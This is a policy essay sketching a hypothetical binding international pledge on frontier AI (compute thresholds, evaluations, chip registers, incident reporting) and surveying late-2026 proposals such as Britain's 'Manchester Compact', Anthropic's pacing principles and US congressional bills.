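The hypothetical pledge below is for a state with frontier AI developers. The last column shows which lines every party would have to accept in the same form.

| Part | What the state promises | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | To cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP or with a listed dangerous capability, including internal and military models | Binding |
| Ceiling | To stop the training, use or release of any model that crosses the shared capability limits without adequate safeguards | Binding |
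| Extra ambition | A stricter national limit, such as a lower compute threshold | Own choice |
| Tests | Tests by its safety institute and a foreign evaluator during training, before internal use and before release | Binding |
| Chips | A register of large clusters, open to inspection | Binding |
| Reporting | Notice of serious incidents within 24 hours and a public report every six months | Binding |
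| Domestic means | Licenses, liability, fines or public ownership | Own choice |
| Review | New limits every six months, with the old ones in force until all parties agree to loosen them | Binding |

Unlike the Paris Agreement, this sketch would bind states to much of what they pledge, because other states could not make up for a failure to meet those commitments. If a state met the ceiling, its choice of fines over licenses would affect mainly its own companies.

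The scope has to be uniform because a government could otherwise move its riskiest project outside the pledge. Including military models is the least realistic part. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on the subject, has drawn criticism for its military exceptions. Neither the United States nor China is likely to admit foreign evaluators to a weapons laboratory. Both countries might accept a count of the chips there, which would at least limit the size of a secret project.

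The tests are also weaker than they look in the table. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. There is no reliable proof that these methods will work on more powerful systems. A state could therefore pass every test in good faith and still exceed the ceiling.

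Governments can stop a model when they want to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The binding lines would oblige a state to use that power when the danger was mainly to other states.

California's law SB 53 falls between a voluntary promise and a common rule, because a large developer writes its own framework but can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. The threat of fines makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. In the Singapore experiment on climate pledges, fines improved compliance without reducing production. States could expect a similar result if they punished only breaches of self-written AI pledges.

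The United States and China would have to join from the start. The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines would need to join next, because they could refuse to supply states that stayed out. This would resemble Nordhaus's climate club, but with a stronger penalty than a tariff. This penalty would work less well against China, which already faces American chip controls and so has less to lose by staying out. Other countries could join soon afterwards, but not much later, because developers could move to countries without rules. Stauffacher's access bargain would give these countries a reason to sign.

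### The politics of late 2026

The proposal with the most official support is the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November 2026 and which Britain will seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

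These guardrails cover the reporting and testing lines of the sample pledge, but they include no numerical ceiling, chip inspections or penalties. The announcement also leaves open whether the compact would be binding. The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both to take part. Britain intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That reverses the usual order in climate policy, where governments found it easier to pledge what they were already doing at home.

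Some company leaders now want national law. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic would have to slow down too, but rivals might suspect it of wanting rules that preserve its lead. In November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders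 beg* (2026).

Congress is considering three major AI proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before an advanced model's release, and another would place government evaluators inside companies. Any of them would give the United States some of the domestic powers it needs to carry out a binding pledge, but none would make a commitment to other countries.

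Trump is the more immediate obstacle. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The first remark suggests he might accept limits that bind China equally, but each side would want proof that the other was complying, which would require inspections.

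A future president could probably join a loose AI agreement modeled on Paris without Senate approval, as President Obama did with the Paris Agreement itself, but a successor could leave it just as easily. Getting Senate approval for a treaty and passing a statute to back it would be much more difficult, but would make the commitment harder to abandon.
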